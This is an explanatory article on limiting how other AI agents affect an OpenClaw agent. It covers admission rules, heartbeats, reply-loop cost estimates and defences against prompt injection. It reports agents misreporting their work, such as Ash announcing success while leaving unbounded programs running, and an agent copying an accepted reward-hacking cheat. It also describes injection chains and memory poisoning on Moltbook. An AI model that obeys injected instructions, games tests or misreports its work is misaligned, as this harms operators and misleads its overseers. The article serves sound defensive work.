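# Blocking and isolating other AI agents from an AI agent's account

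## How an agent's account comes to act on other agents' messages

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps, for example by sending messages, running commands or editing files. Many agents now have accounts on chat services and social networks. Anyone who can write to such an account, including other agents, can affect what the agent does. Blocking and isolation are ways to limit that effect.

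The operator is the person or company that deploys an agent and controls its settings. A provider such as Anthropic usually supplies the model. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers probe a small group of agents on private chat servers for two weeks. The paper uses "non-owner" for anyone who talks to an agent without administrative authority over it. By this definition, another operator's agent is a non-owner, however official its messages look.

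An agent account is the account an agent uses to read and write on a platform. It may be a bot account that the operator registered for the agent or the operator's own account. On WhatsApp, for instance, the agent software OpenClaw has no separate bot user. It works through the operator's account and can see the groups the operator belongs to, so other members may not know that an agent is present.

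### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is free, open-source software for running an agent, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its core is a gateway, a program on the operator's own machine or server that connects a language model the operator chooses to chat services, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw's security recommendations include a warning against giving untrusted parties direct access to the agent's chat channels. The researchers set this warning aside for their experiment, as does anyone who runs an agent on a public platform.

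Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where agents, most of them running OpenClaw, post, comment and vote, while humans are officially there only to watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026. Meta bought it in March and hired its founders (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). According to DigitalToday, the terms of use previously held the AI itself responsible for posts, but now make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

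The forum was still running in late 2026, though with far fewer regular participants than registered agents. In early June the site claimed about 2.9 million registered agents and listed some 207,000 of them as human-verified. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments made between late January and mid-June. These came from 181,585 agents, of which only 30,076 ran on a regular schedule and produced at least ten items. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that activity peaked in the second week, and that tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks while only hundreds lasted three months or more. An operator who blocks Moltbook accounts one at a time will therefore often block accounts that would soon have stopped posting anyway.

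### The path of a message

If an operator runs an OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel and another company's bot posts a message there, Discord has to deliver the message to the gateway before any of the operator's rules can apply. Some platforms don't deliver every message. OpenClaw's connection to Google Chat, for example, receives ordinary messages only if they mention the agent, so the operator doesn't have to decide how to handle the rest.

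The gateway then applies the admission rule, which decides whose messages may start a turn. A turn is one run of the agent's model. OpenClaw's *Groups*, a page of the software's documentation, gives the order of the checks:

- Does the operator accept messages from this channel? The default is an allowlist, a list of the only channels or accounts that the gateway admits. If the list is empty, the gateway drops every group message.
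- Does the message mention the agent? By default it must. If it does not, the gateway starts no turn but keeps the text.

A message becomes a request to the agent if it passes both checks and meets any restrictions on its sender, including OpenClaw's separate settings for bots.

On Discord, Slack, Telegram and Microsoft Teams, a reply to one of the agent's own messages counts as a mention, so a bot that replies to whatever the agent posts will keep passing the mention check without naming the agent. Users can currently switch this off in OpenClaw's settings for Slack, but not for Discord, Telegram or Teams.

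Once the gateway admits the message, the model reads its context, which is everything it is given during that turn. In OpenClaw the context includes the operator's instruction files, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool use and the new message. The model may answer in text or call a tool, for instance to run a command or open a web page. The gateway carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which can then call another tool. When the model finishes, the gateway by default posts the model's final text in the channel.

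OpenClaw also treats every group message it admits as needing an answer, unless the operator has explicitly allowed silence. This is sensible when a person has asked a question, but between two agents it makes a reply loop more likely, in which each agent's reply starts the other's next turn and nothing ends the exchange.

All these checks happen at admission. If the operator changes the rules during a turn, the turn continues under the old rules and its reply still goes out. The agent may therefore answer a bot once more after the operator blocks it mid-conversation.

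### Messages that the model sees without being asked to answer

A message that isn't allowed to start a turn can still reach the model. Suppose the other company's bot posts three messages in the Discord channel without mentioning anyone. The gateway stores them without starting a turn. An hour later the operator mentions the agent and asks it to summarise the discussion. The gateway places the three stored messages in the context along with the request, so the model reads them.

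OpenClaw has separate controls for who can trigger the agent ("trigger authorization") and what text the model sees ("context visibility"). By default, its allowlists govern only the first, so quoted messages, thread history and forwarded text reach the model whoever wrote them. An operator can limit this material to listed senders, with or without an exception for explicitly quoted messages. The operator can also set the number of stored group messages to zero. Each of these settings can hide part of the conversation from the agent, which will then answer questions about it badly.

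OpenClaw selects the tools for a turn according to the account that started it, regardless of who else's text is in the context. In the example, the operator started the turn, so the operator's tools are available while the model reads the bot's messages. If the model follows an instruction in one of those messages (prompt injection), it can act with more authority than the bot would have had if the gateway had admitted it directly. A block that only stops the bot from starting turns may not prevent this.

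### Turns started by a timer

An agent can also start work when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's main mechanism for this is the heartbeat, a turn that the gateway starts at regular intervals. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login, and the operator can change it or set it to zero to switch the heartbeat off. At each interval the gateway sends the model a standard prompt, in the form of a user message, to read and follow a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway normally hides. OpenClaw can also run scheduled tasks at set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning.

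Agents use heartbeats for ordinary tasks such as checking an inbox or calendar, and also to take part in Moltbook. Signing up amounts to adding a checklist task to fetch the latest posts and engage with them, according to *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular. Goldberg's *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook* quotes the forum's instructions for agents to check again once four or more hours have passed since the last check.

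On Discord, the other bot's message arrives first, and the gateway then determines whether to start a turn. With a heartbeat, a timer has already started the turn, on the operator's authority, when the model uses a tool to fetch the feed. The other agents' posts arrive as the result of that tool call, and the admission rule never checks their authors because their posts didn't start the turn. An operator who has blocked a bot on Discord may therefore still find the agent reading the same bot's posts on Moltbook, and commenting on them, a few hours later.

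To close this route, the operator has to change something other than the list of admitted senders. The simplest step is to delete the feed from the checklist. Removing the tools the agent uses to reach the forum also works, as does switching off the heartbeat, though that also stops the inbox and calendar checks. If the agent is to keep reading the feed, something has to filter the posts after the agent fetches them and before the model reads them.

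Feed text can also end up in the operator's private conversation with the agent, a more sensitive place than a group message would reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* that a heartbeat runs by default in the same session as that conversation. Text the model reads in the background can remain in the context when the operator next asks a question, and the chat window does not normally show that text to the operator. They tested a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. The shared session is still the default, but the documentation now includes an option to give each heartbeat a fresh session.

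The same default weakens a common precaution. OpenClaw's documentation describes a setup where public groups run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few tools, while the operator's private chat keeps full access to the machine. The heartbeat runs in the private session unless the operator moves it, so a post from the feed reaches the session with full access, even though the same post would have gone to the sandbox if it had come through a group chat.

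Checking a source repeatedly also causes a practical problem, even when nobody is hostile. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering emails it had already answered because the instruction had no stopping condition. They eventually restricted it to unread messages. A chat message normally reaches the gateway once, but a feed or inbox presents the same items at every visit unless someone has arranged for the agent to keep track of what it has already seen. However, the agents in that study rarely scheduled tasks unless their owners directed them to, which suggests that an operator can usually find most of the timed turns by reading the checklist and the list of scheduled tasks.

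### Blocking, rate limiting and isolation

A block is an admission rule that refuses a named account or a class of accounts, such as all accounts the platform marks as automated. Because it works by identity, it depends on the operator knowing who is writing. It also restricts only incoming messages. Blocking the Discord bot stops its messages from starting turns, but the agent can still post in a channel where the bot reads and responds.

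A rate limit caps the number of messages or turns in a given period, and the account still accepts the other bot's messages up to that cap. This limits the cost of a runaway exchange even if the operator hasn't recognised the other party as a bot. It does little against a harmful instruction, because one accepted message is enough to deliver it.

Isolation cuts an agent off from some or all other agents, in what it receives, what it sends or both. Blocking the other company's bot is one part of isolating the agent in the example from it in both directions. The operator would have to refuse the bot's messages, keep its text out of the agent's context, stop the agent from reading its posts on Moltbook and prevent the agent from writing where the bot can read.

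### Where a restriction can sit

Any of these measures can sit on the platform, in the operator's software or in the instructions that the model reads.

The company that runs the platform controls its restrictions. Discord can suspend a bot or limit how often it posts, and Meta can do the same on Moltbook. The operator can use only the controls the company offers. Platform restrictions have the advantage of stopping a message before it reaches the operator's machine.

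The operator controls the software, which in OpenClaw means the gateway's allowlists, its mention check and its limits on which tools a given sender or channel may use. Ordinary program code applies these rules, so nothing written in a message can create an exception. However, the gateway's message rules cover only messages that chat services deliver to it, not a feed that the model fetches itself.

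The model's instructions are mostly the operator's too, although the provider also shapes the model's behaviour through training. OpenClaw places several instruction files in the context at every turn, and an operator could write in one of them that the agent must not answer other bots. Moltbook's own instructions similarly advise agents that following other accounts "should be rare" and list conditions for it. The model usually complies, but Goldberg, whose company sells security tools for agents, warns that agents do not follow prompts with complete reliability and that security should not depend on prompts. Such an instruction also cannot take effect until the other agent's text is already in the context.

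Outsiders can also change an agent's instructions more easily than they should be able to change the gateway's settings. Agents in OpenClaw can edit their own instruction files. Irregular describes how an agent might copy a malicious Moltbook post into its heartbeat checklist, after which it would read the post's demand at every heartbeat as if the operator had written it. Goldberg found a more direct route. Agents downloaded a new copy of Moltbook's instruction file every four hours, so whoever controlled the file's web address could rewrite part of their instructions.

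## Estimating the risk of reply loops and wasted resources

Two agents can get stuck in a reply loop while both work as their operators intended. Suppose the operator's agent on Discord answers every message it admits, as OpenClaw agents do by default, and the other company's bot does the same. The bot asks a question and the agent answers it. The bot says thank you, the agent offers further help, and the bot responds to the offer. Each message is a reasonable reply to the one before. People end such an exchange when they lose interest or have something else to do, but a message to an agent starts another turn even if it contains only a thank-you.

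An agent may also be unable to stop replying even when it says it will. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed an agent called Ash to leave the Discord server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed. The problem is worse when the other party is also an agent, because each announcement gives it another message to answer.

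### How many replies a message draws

Suppose that n agents share a channel and that each answers any other agent's message with probability p, independently of the rest. A message then has n − 1 possible repliers and draws on average

m = (n − 1)p

replies. Those replies draw m² further replies on average, then m³, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected length of the whole exchange, including the first message, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m). If m is above 1, the sum has no limit and the exchange can grow without end. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to judge whether an infection will spread.

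| Agents (n) | Chance of answering (p) | Replies per message (m) | Expected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no end |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 | no limit |

With five agents at p = 0.3, one message leads on average to about 38 messages in the twentieth round of replies, and about 225 in total by then. Removing one agent lowers m to 0.9 and the expected length to about 10 messages. An operator usually controls only one of the five, but withdrawing that one is enough to make the exchange die out. With ten agents, withdrawing one would only lower m from 2.7 to 2.4, and the other nine would carry on, although the operator would no longer be paying for any of the messages.

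Two agents can't multiply messages in this way, because m then equals p and can't exceed 1. The length of their exchange depends on how often either one stays silent. If the other company's bot always answers and the operator's agent answers nine times in ten, an exchange that the bot starts will last 19 messages on average. The operator's agent can therefore end the exchange without the bot's cooperation, if its software lets it stay silent.

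Averages can mislead an operator who watches only a few exchanges. Under the same assumptions, about 60 per cent of exchanges among the five agents end on their own even though m is 1.2, so an afternoon without a runaway loop is poor evidence that the channel is safe. Among four agents, about a third of first messages get no reply, but exchanges average 10 messages with a standard deviation of 25, and an occasional one will run well past 50.

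The operator can estimate m from a log by calculating the fraction of all agent-posted messages that answered another agent. If 180 out of 200 did, m is about 0.9. The estimate is rough because p is not constant. OpenClaw's mention check keeps p low for messages addressed to nobody, but its rule that a reply counts as a mention pushes p close to 1 once two agents are answering each other. Some agents also answer several waiting messages together in one turn, which lowers m. The calculation is more useful for judging the effect of a change, such as admitting a sixth agent, than for predicting how long a conversation will last.

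### What a loop costs

Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. The model keeps nothing in memory between turns, so the operator's software sends it the thread again each time. If every message is 200 tokens long, the model reads about 200 tokens on the first turn, 400 on the second and 200k on turn k. Over N turns this adds up to

200 × (1 + 2 + … + N) ≈ 100N² tokens.

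A loop of 1,000 turns therefore involves reading about 100 million tokens, although the agents write only 200,000. Doubling the number of turns would quadruple the number of tokens read. The last hundred turns account for about 19 million tokens and the first hundred for only 1 million, so an operator who stops the loop at turn 100 avoids 99 per cent of the expense. If the two agents have different operators, each pays for about half.

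This assumes no caching or truncation. With caching, the provider charges less for text it has recently processed, but the total still grows with the square of the thread's length. With truncation, if the software drops or summarises older messages once the thread reaches 20,000 tokens, the number of tokens read per turn stops rising after 100 turns, and the 1,000 turns come to about 19 million tokens. The agent's instruction files add a fixed amount to every turn in either case.

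Storage can run out too. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations. Each created a file and added to it after every interaction. The researcher then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the email server stopped working. Neither agent had told its operator that the storage was filling up. The attack was deliberate, but an agent that records every conversation would build up the same kind of file during an accidental loop.

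### The loop tests in *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues also tried to cause loops deliberately. They used Ash and another agent, Flux. Both had the same operator and ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and could execute any command there. A researcher with no authority over either agent made four attempts through Discord, each more likely than the last to produce a loop.

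The researcher began by asking Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one and checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes. It then reported that the files were stable, and stopped checking.

In the second request, the researcher tried to cause a loop by telling Ash to record the time of each check in its heartbeat checklist and to monitor the same file for staleness, so that every check would change the file being checked. Ash did not loop, but it started two background programs with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the programs later. It then offered to build a bigger version and left the two programs running.

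In the third attempt, the researcher told Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux's own Discord messages came back to it tagged with its user ID, and it took them for messages from a twin. It posted that it was "the same agent in two session contexts" or a copy made from the same files, and began publishing its source code so the supposed twin could compare. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake in a post but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation. Software that feeds an agent its own messages adds a possible replier that the operator's estimate does not include.

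Finally, the researcher instructed both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. These instructions set p to 1. Starting from a question about how agents might coordinate, Ash and Flux designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a reusable set of instructions for agents. Flux also scheduled a job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

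The background programs and scheduled jobs may matter more to an operator than the conversations. They can keep running after the last message, and blocking the other agent does not stop them.

#### Nine days or one hour

Published accounts differ on how long the relay exchange lasted. In the first version of their paper, dated 23 February 2026, Shapira and colleagues wrote that it lasted "at least nine days", used about 60,000 tokens, and ran for over a week before the operator intervened. Early press coverage, including The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, repeated these figures. According to the later version on the project's website, which gives no token count, the exchange lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs.

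The likely explanation is that the team checked its text against the logs. According to the project's home page, Chris Wendler, one of the lead researchers, proposed on 22 February using the coding agent Claude Code to compare every case study with the raw records. Shapira and colleagues set up a separate page for the resulting corrections. The home page also dates the end of the study to 17 February, nine days after the exchange began, so the first version may have counted the conversation as still going on because nobody had seen it finish.

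The original numbers also fit together badly, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, or perhaps one or two messages. One hour is the better figure for the duration, and it makes the result less alarming, since two agents explicitly instructed to keep answering each other did eventually stop without help. An operator can't count on that, because a second pair might have run longer. The researchers set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do.

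#### The false alarm

The tests grew out of a false alarm about an infinite loop. Earlier in the project, the agents' operator saw two bots posting in quick alternation, panicked, and took Flux down without checking what was starting their turns. Shapira and colleagues later found that a user had stepped in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more.

#### The objection to the set-up

OpenClaw's defenders can object that the researchers tested it in conditions it wasn't meant for. Tangermann, in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, quotes the software's documentation, which assumes a personal assistant with "one trusted operator boundary" and disclaims protection between hostile users who share an agent. Shapira and colleagues accept the point in the later version of their paper, where they call their set-up "homebrewed" and acknowledge that it did not follow OpenClaw's advice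 about untrusted parties.

The objection is fair for the relay test, where a stranger gave both agents the instruction that kept them talking. An operator who followed the advice would have shut the stranger out. The objection is weaker for an agent on a public platform, where strangers and their agents can write to it by design. It also doesn't cover loops in which every participant is trusted, such as one Anthropic ran into in its own office.

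### Agents that drift into pointless talk

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's model Claude ran a small office shop under the name Claudius. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs later added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager to set sales targets and curb Claudius's discounting. The two agents discussed business in their own Slack channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night and that the conversation had turned to "eternal transcendence".

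In the messages Anthropic published, the exchange kept going because each announcement of the end gave the other agent something to congratulate. Seymour Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius welcomed this as the ultimate final recognition and promised an ultimate final response of its own. One message gives a duration of 12 hours 47 minutes, but that is the agents' own figure and might not be accurate. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", so instructions to the model can work, at least when one company controls both agents.

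Anthropic had seen something similar when it connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* sums up the outcome as "bliss, Sanskrit and emojis". Operators can learn less from that test than from the shop, because the two instances had no job to return to, while Claudius and Seymour Cash drifted despite having targets, customers and stock.

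In both cases the two agents ran on the same underlying model, as did Ash and Flux. Such pairs may drift more easily, since neither agent is likely to treat the other's replies as odd, but none of these cases includes a mixed pair for comparison. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, so an operator would do better to measure how often the current agent stays silent than to assume it behaves as Claudius did.

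Drift can look productive. Ash and Flux produced a protocol and a skill that nobody responsible for the agents had asked for, but someone glancing at the channel would take both for useful work.

### Why counting contacts overstates the problem

An operator who treats every exchange between bots as a fault can be badly mistaken, as research on Wikipedia shows. Wikipedia has long used bots for routine editing, and their accounts are easy to identify because the site approves and flags them. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, using reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, as a measure of disagreement. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times.

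The paper contains reasons for caution. Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions, which may have followed slightly different naming rules. If so, the bots were working as intended but undoing each other's work. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this conflict had ended by the time they wrote, because Wikipedia had moved the links to a central database, Wikidata, in 2013.

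Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, re-examined the bots' reverts. They sorted the reverts using the notes that editors leave with each change, and read individual cases in context. The overwhelming majority were routine and productive work, some of it collaborative.

Their opening example is from March 2013, after the period covered by the original study. Within 20 days, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to delete links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator had applied for permission, Wikipedia's bot approval group had agreed, and the job finished as planned without major objections. By a simple count, this would still be the largest bot fight ever recorded.

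Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that bots sometimes fight. They draw on earlier research in which a single revert meant little, but repeated reverts back and forth were a good indication of an edit war. The same distinction applies to messages. If the operator's agent exchanges 200 messages a day with a courier's bot, these may be one question and one answer for each of 100 parcels. A single chain of 200 messages is more likely to be a loop. When estimating m, the operator should leave out, or at least look at separately, exchanges that a customer or a delivery set off and that ended once the task was done.

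### Signs of a loop

The logs of the gateway and the provider's usage records contain most of what an operator needs to recognise a loop:

- No person, scheduled task or outside event has started a turn for some time, and each agent's message has started the other's next turn. Checking this would have spared Flux, because the log would have shown a person writing every few messages.
- Two accounts take turns at a nearly constant interval. The interval may be a few seconds if messages start the turns, or half an hour if heartbeats do. Wikipedia's bots typically took about a month to revert each other, so a slow loop won't show up in an hour's traffic.
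- The number of tokens the model reads rises with every turn while the length of its replies stays about the same. This sign disappears once truncation sets in.
- The messages contain thanks, praise, summaries of earlier summaries or repeated goodbyes. If they contain what looks like real work, the operator should ask who wanted it.
- One account seems to be talking to itself, as Flux did.
- Background programs or scheduled jobs remain after the task that created them is over. The operator has to look for these on the machine itself, since Ash reported success and left its programs running.

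None of these signs is conclusive, and a busy but useful exchange can show two or three of them. When the log is unclear, the operator can hold back the agent's next reply for a few minutes. If only two agents are involved and each was only answering the other, the channel will go quiet. If a person was driving the conversation, they will probably write again to ask what happened, and the operator will have delayed the exchange by a few minutes without blocking a useful agent.

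## Instructions and bad conduct that pass between agents

A message from another agent can do harm without starting a loop. It may contain an instruction that the operator's agent follows or an example of bad behavior that the agent copies.

### Why models follow instructions in what they read

A language model receives its whole context as one long sequence of text. The software labels where each part came from, and providers train their models to give an operator's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are themselves just text, and the training produces only a tendency, which a well-written message can overcome. OpenClaw's labels could also be clearer. Zhang and colleagues point out that its session does not cleanly separate what the agent reads during a heartbeat from what the user told it.

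Providers can't train a model to ignore every instruction it reads, because agents are often useful when they act on one. Suppose the other company's bot asks in the Discord channel for a file. If the operator wanted a summary of the channel, the agent should report the request but not send the file. But if the operator told the agent to sort out a late delivery with a courier's bot, and that bot asks for the order number, the agent should send it. The right response depends on what the operator would want, which the model has to guess, and an attacker tries to make it guess wrong.

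An attacker can reach the operator's agent through another agent. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) describes how one bot's output becomes another bot's input. If a stranger's post gets the courier's bot to add a sentence to its next message, the operator's agent will read that sentence in a message from an account it has good reason to trust. If the operator's agent repeats the sentence, it reaches a third agent. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes such chains, and Tran warns that a single injection could spread this way through an entire network of agents.

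Getting agents to keep passing a message on seems to be hard on an open forum. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages that urged an agent to adopt a belief or take an action, and to pass the message on. When agents met in pairs, with their contexts wiped between meetings, the best messages kept spreading. The researchers then built a copy of Moltbook, where the same procedure failed. They got moderate spread on one model only by combining the message with a conventional computer virus. The agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

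Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning in an agent's instructions gave it near-total immunity. Adding one takes so little effort that an operator has little reason not to try it. However, the warning was about self-spreading ideas, and the tests don't show that it would stop an injection meant only to make one agent do one thing.

### Counting attacks on Moltbook

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments made on Moltbook from 28 to 31 January, the forum's first days. They found instructions aimed at AI readers in 506 posts, or 2.6 per cent. The account with the most such posts was trying to collect upvotes and followers.

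According to this report, one account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for Moltbook's programming interface (61 per cent) and accounted for 18 of the 21 matches for manipulative language (86 per cent). The most active account among the 506 posts wrote only 60 of them (12 per cent). These findings are narrower than the claim Tran and others have taken from the report, that one actor was behind most of the injections.

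In a larger sample, the attacks again look more concentrated. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, dated 28 January to 13 February. It found that on 31 January alone, two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 1,884 posts containing an injection. One was the account with 60 posts in Riegler and Gautam's sample, which held fewer than half of the posts Moltbook then reported. Blocking both accounts would have stopped all 1,884 posts, but more than 1,000 appeared within one minute, so few operators could have reacted in time.

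10a Labs also used a language model to classify every post, and specialists checked a sample of about 400 and the posts that the model flagged as malicious. 10a Labs reports that 18.28 per cent of posts were harmful. Most of these were classified as "manipulative", the category where the specialists disagreed with the model most often. 10a Labs warns that this category may include too much. Only 1.48 per cent of all posts were malicious, and these included ordinary scams. The largest group of malicious posts advertised automated trading signals and came from two accounts.

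*Behind the Prompt* (2026) gives yet another figure, 12.8 per cent of posts with adversarial content.

| Study | Posts | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 | 28–31 January | Instructions aimed at AI readers | 2.6% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 | 28 January–13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 | 28 January–13 February | Malicious posts only, including scams | 1.48% |
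| *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737 | First 12 days | Adversarial content | 12.8% |

These shares differ largely because they are based on different definitions, and only the first is close to a rate of prompt injection. All of them come from the forum's first three weeks, so they are a poor indication of what an agent would encounter there in late 2026.

10a Labs found harmful posts in ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools, so keeping an agent to respectable communities won't keep it away from them. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Permiso found agents on Moltbook with instructions to use prompt injection against other agents. An operator therefore can't assume that a hostile message comes from a malfunctioning agent, or that the agent's owner would want to know about it.

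### How many agents obeyed

None of these counts shows how many agents followed the instructions in the posts. 10a Labs says it measured exposure, not compromise. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used emotional posts to draw agents to its other posts, which contained instructions for transferring cryptocurrency. Zenity Labs could not verify whether any agent had sent money, but it found agents warning others about the attack in the comments.

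The missing number, the share of injections that an agent obeys, makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose an agent reads 100 posts a day and 2.6 per cent of them contain an injection, so that it reads 78 injections in a month. If it obeys one injection in 10,000, the chance that it obeys at least one in a month is under 1 per cent. At one in 1,000 the chance is about 7.5 per cent, and at one in 100 it is 54 per cent. The calculation treats the posts as independent, but many were copies of each other, and an agent that ignored the first copy would probably ignore the rest.

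Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* came closer to measuring obedience. Researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a harmless link, and in under a week the linked page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique IP addresses in more than 70 countries. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent can use several IP addresses and several agents can share one, but the article's conclusion refers to hundreds of agents. The test shows that a stranger's post could make many agents act, but it gives no rate of obedience because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored them.

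Opening a link is a small request, and an agent that agrees to it might still refuse to send money or a private file. At least one attack has led to theft, in the case involving the agents Grok and Bankr. But even a harmless-looking link matters, because the linked page becomes part of the agent's context and may contain further instructions.

The forum's own instructions provide some indirect evidence. *Form Without Function* (2026) compared activity before and after Moltbook changed the files that agents fetch and follow. Posts fell by 48 per cent after a redesign of the heartbeat checklist around 1 March. The comparison covers only four days after the change and has no control group. Posts had risen by 160 per cent after another change on 25 February, so part of the fall may have reversed that rise. The agents had been set up to follow this checklist, so the result shows how much an outside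 text can steer them once their operators have approved it, not how easily a stranger can.

### False information that outlasts a block

Blocking an account has no effect on text the agent has already saved. The heartbeat study by Zhang and colleagues measured how easily such text gets into an agent's memory, using posts that contained false information but no instructions.

The researchers built a closed copy of Moltbook and let five OpenClaw agents browse it during heartbeats. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities. Of the nine misleading posts the researchers wrote, three recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. The researchers then gave each agent a related task, and a language model judged whether the agent had relied on the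 false information.

In the first experiment, the task followed immediately in the same session. When the post appeared to come from a forum moderator and every comment agreed with it, the false information misled the agent with the "bold" personality 61 per cent of the time and the "skeptical" one 17 per cent. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, which is a problem for operators because anyone with several accounts can fake agreement.

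The researchers then tested whether the information carried over into a new session. After the agent had browsed the forum and done some unrelated tasks, they asked it to save its notes, with prompts ranging from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the whole session. They then closed the session and gave the agent the task in a new one. The agent had read only the misleading post in one version of the test, and twenty posts including the misleading one in a more realistic version.

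| Request to save notes | Saved (single post) | Misled later (single post) | Saved (one of twenty) | Misled later (one of twenty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to review the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

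Each figure comes from 45 runs (five agents and nine posts), so the small differences in the last two columns may be due to chance. The agents had no web search in these runs. With web search, the highest rates of misled answers fell from 75.6 to 42.2 per cent and from 17.8 to 11.1 per cent. The agents did not always use the search, and some trusted the forum even after searching.

OpenClaw loads the agent's long-term memory file at the start of a session. A saved note may not record where the information came from, so the agent can later present a stranger's claim as something it knows. Blocking the stranger doesn't delete the note. To remove it, the operator has to read the memory files and recognise the claim as false, which is harder than spotting an instruction that doesn't belong there.

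Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can save notes by itself before it compresses a long conversation. So the first row of the table doesn't show that the agent is safe as long as nobody asks it to save anything.

The study is also limited to one small model and an early version of OpenClaw. The researchers did not test their proposed remedies, such as recording the source of every note or running heartbeats in a separate session.

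An operator cleaning up after an infection should start with the files that the software adds to every context. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested pairs of agents and found that an agent with the self-spreading message in such a file infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent when the message was in any other file, because once the agent's context was wiped, the agent often overlooked the message or dismissed it.

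### Agents that copy a cheat

An agent can also pick up bad conduct from another agent that has not asked it to do anything. The best evidence is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. That total counts each model session as one agent, except that sessions with several rounds count once per round. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

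Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were told not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

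When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or not accepted by the system. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

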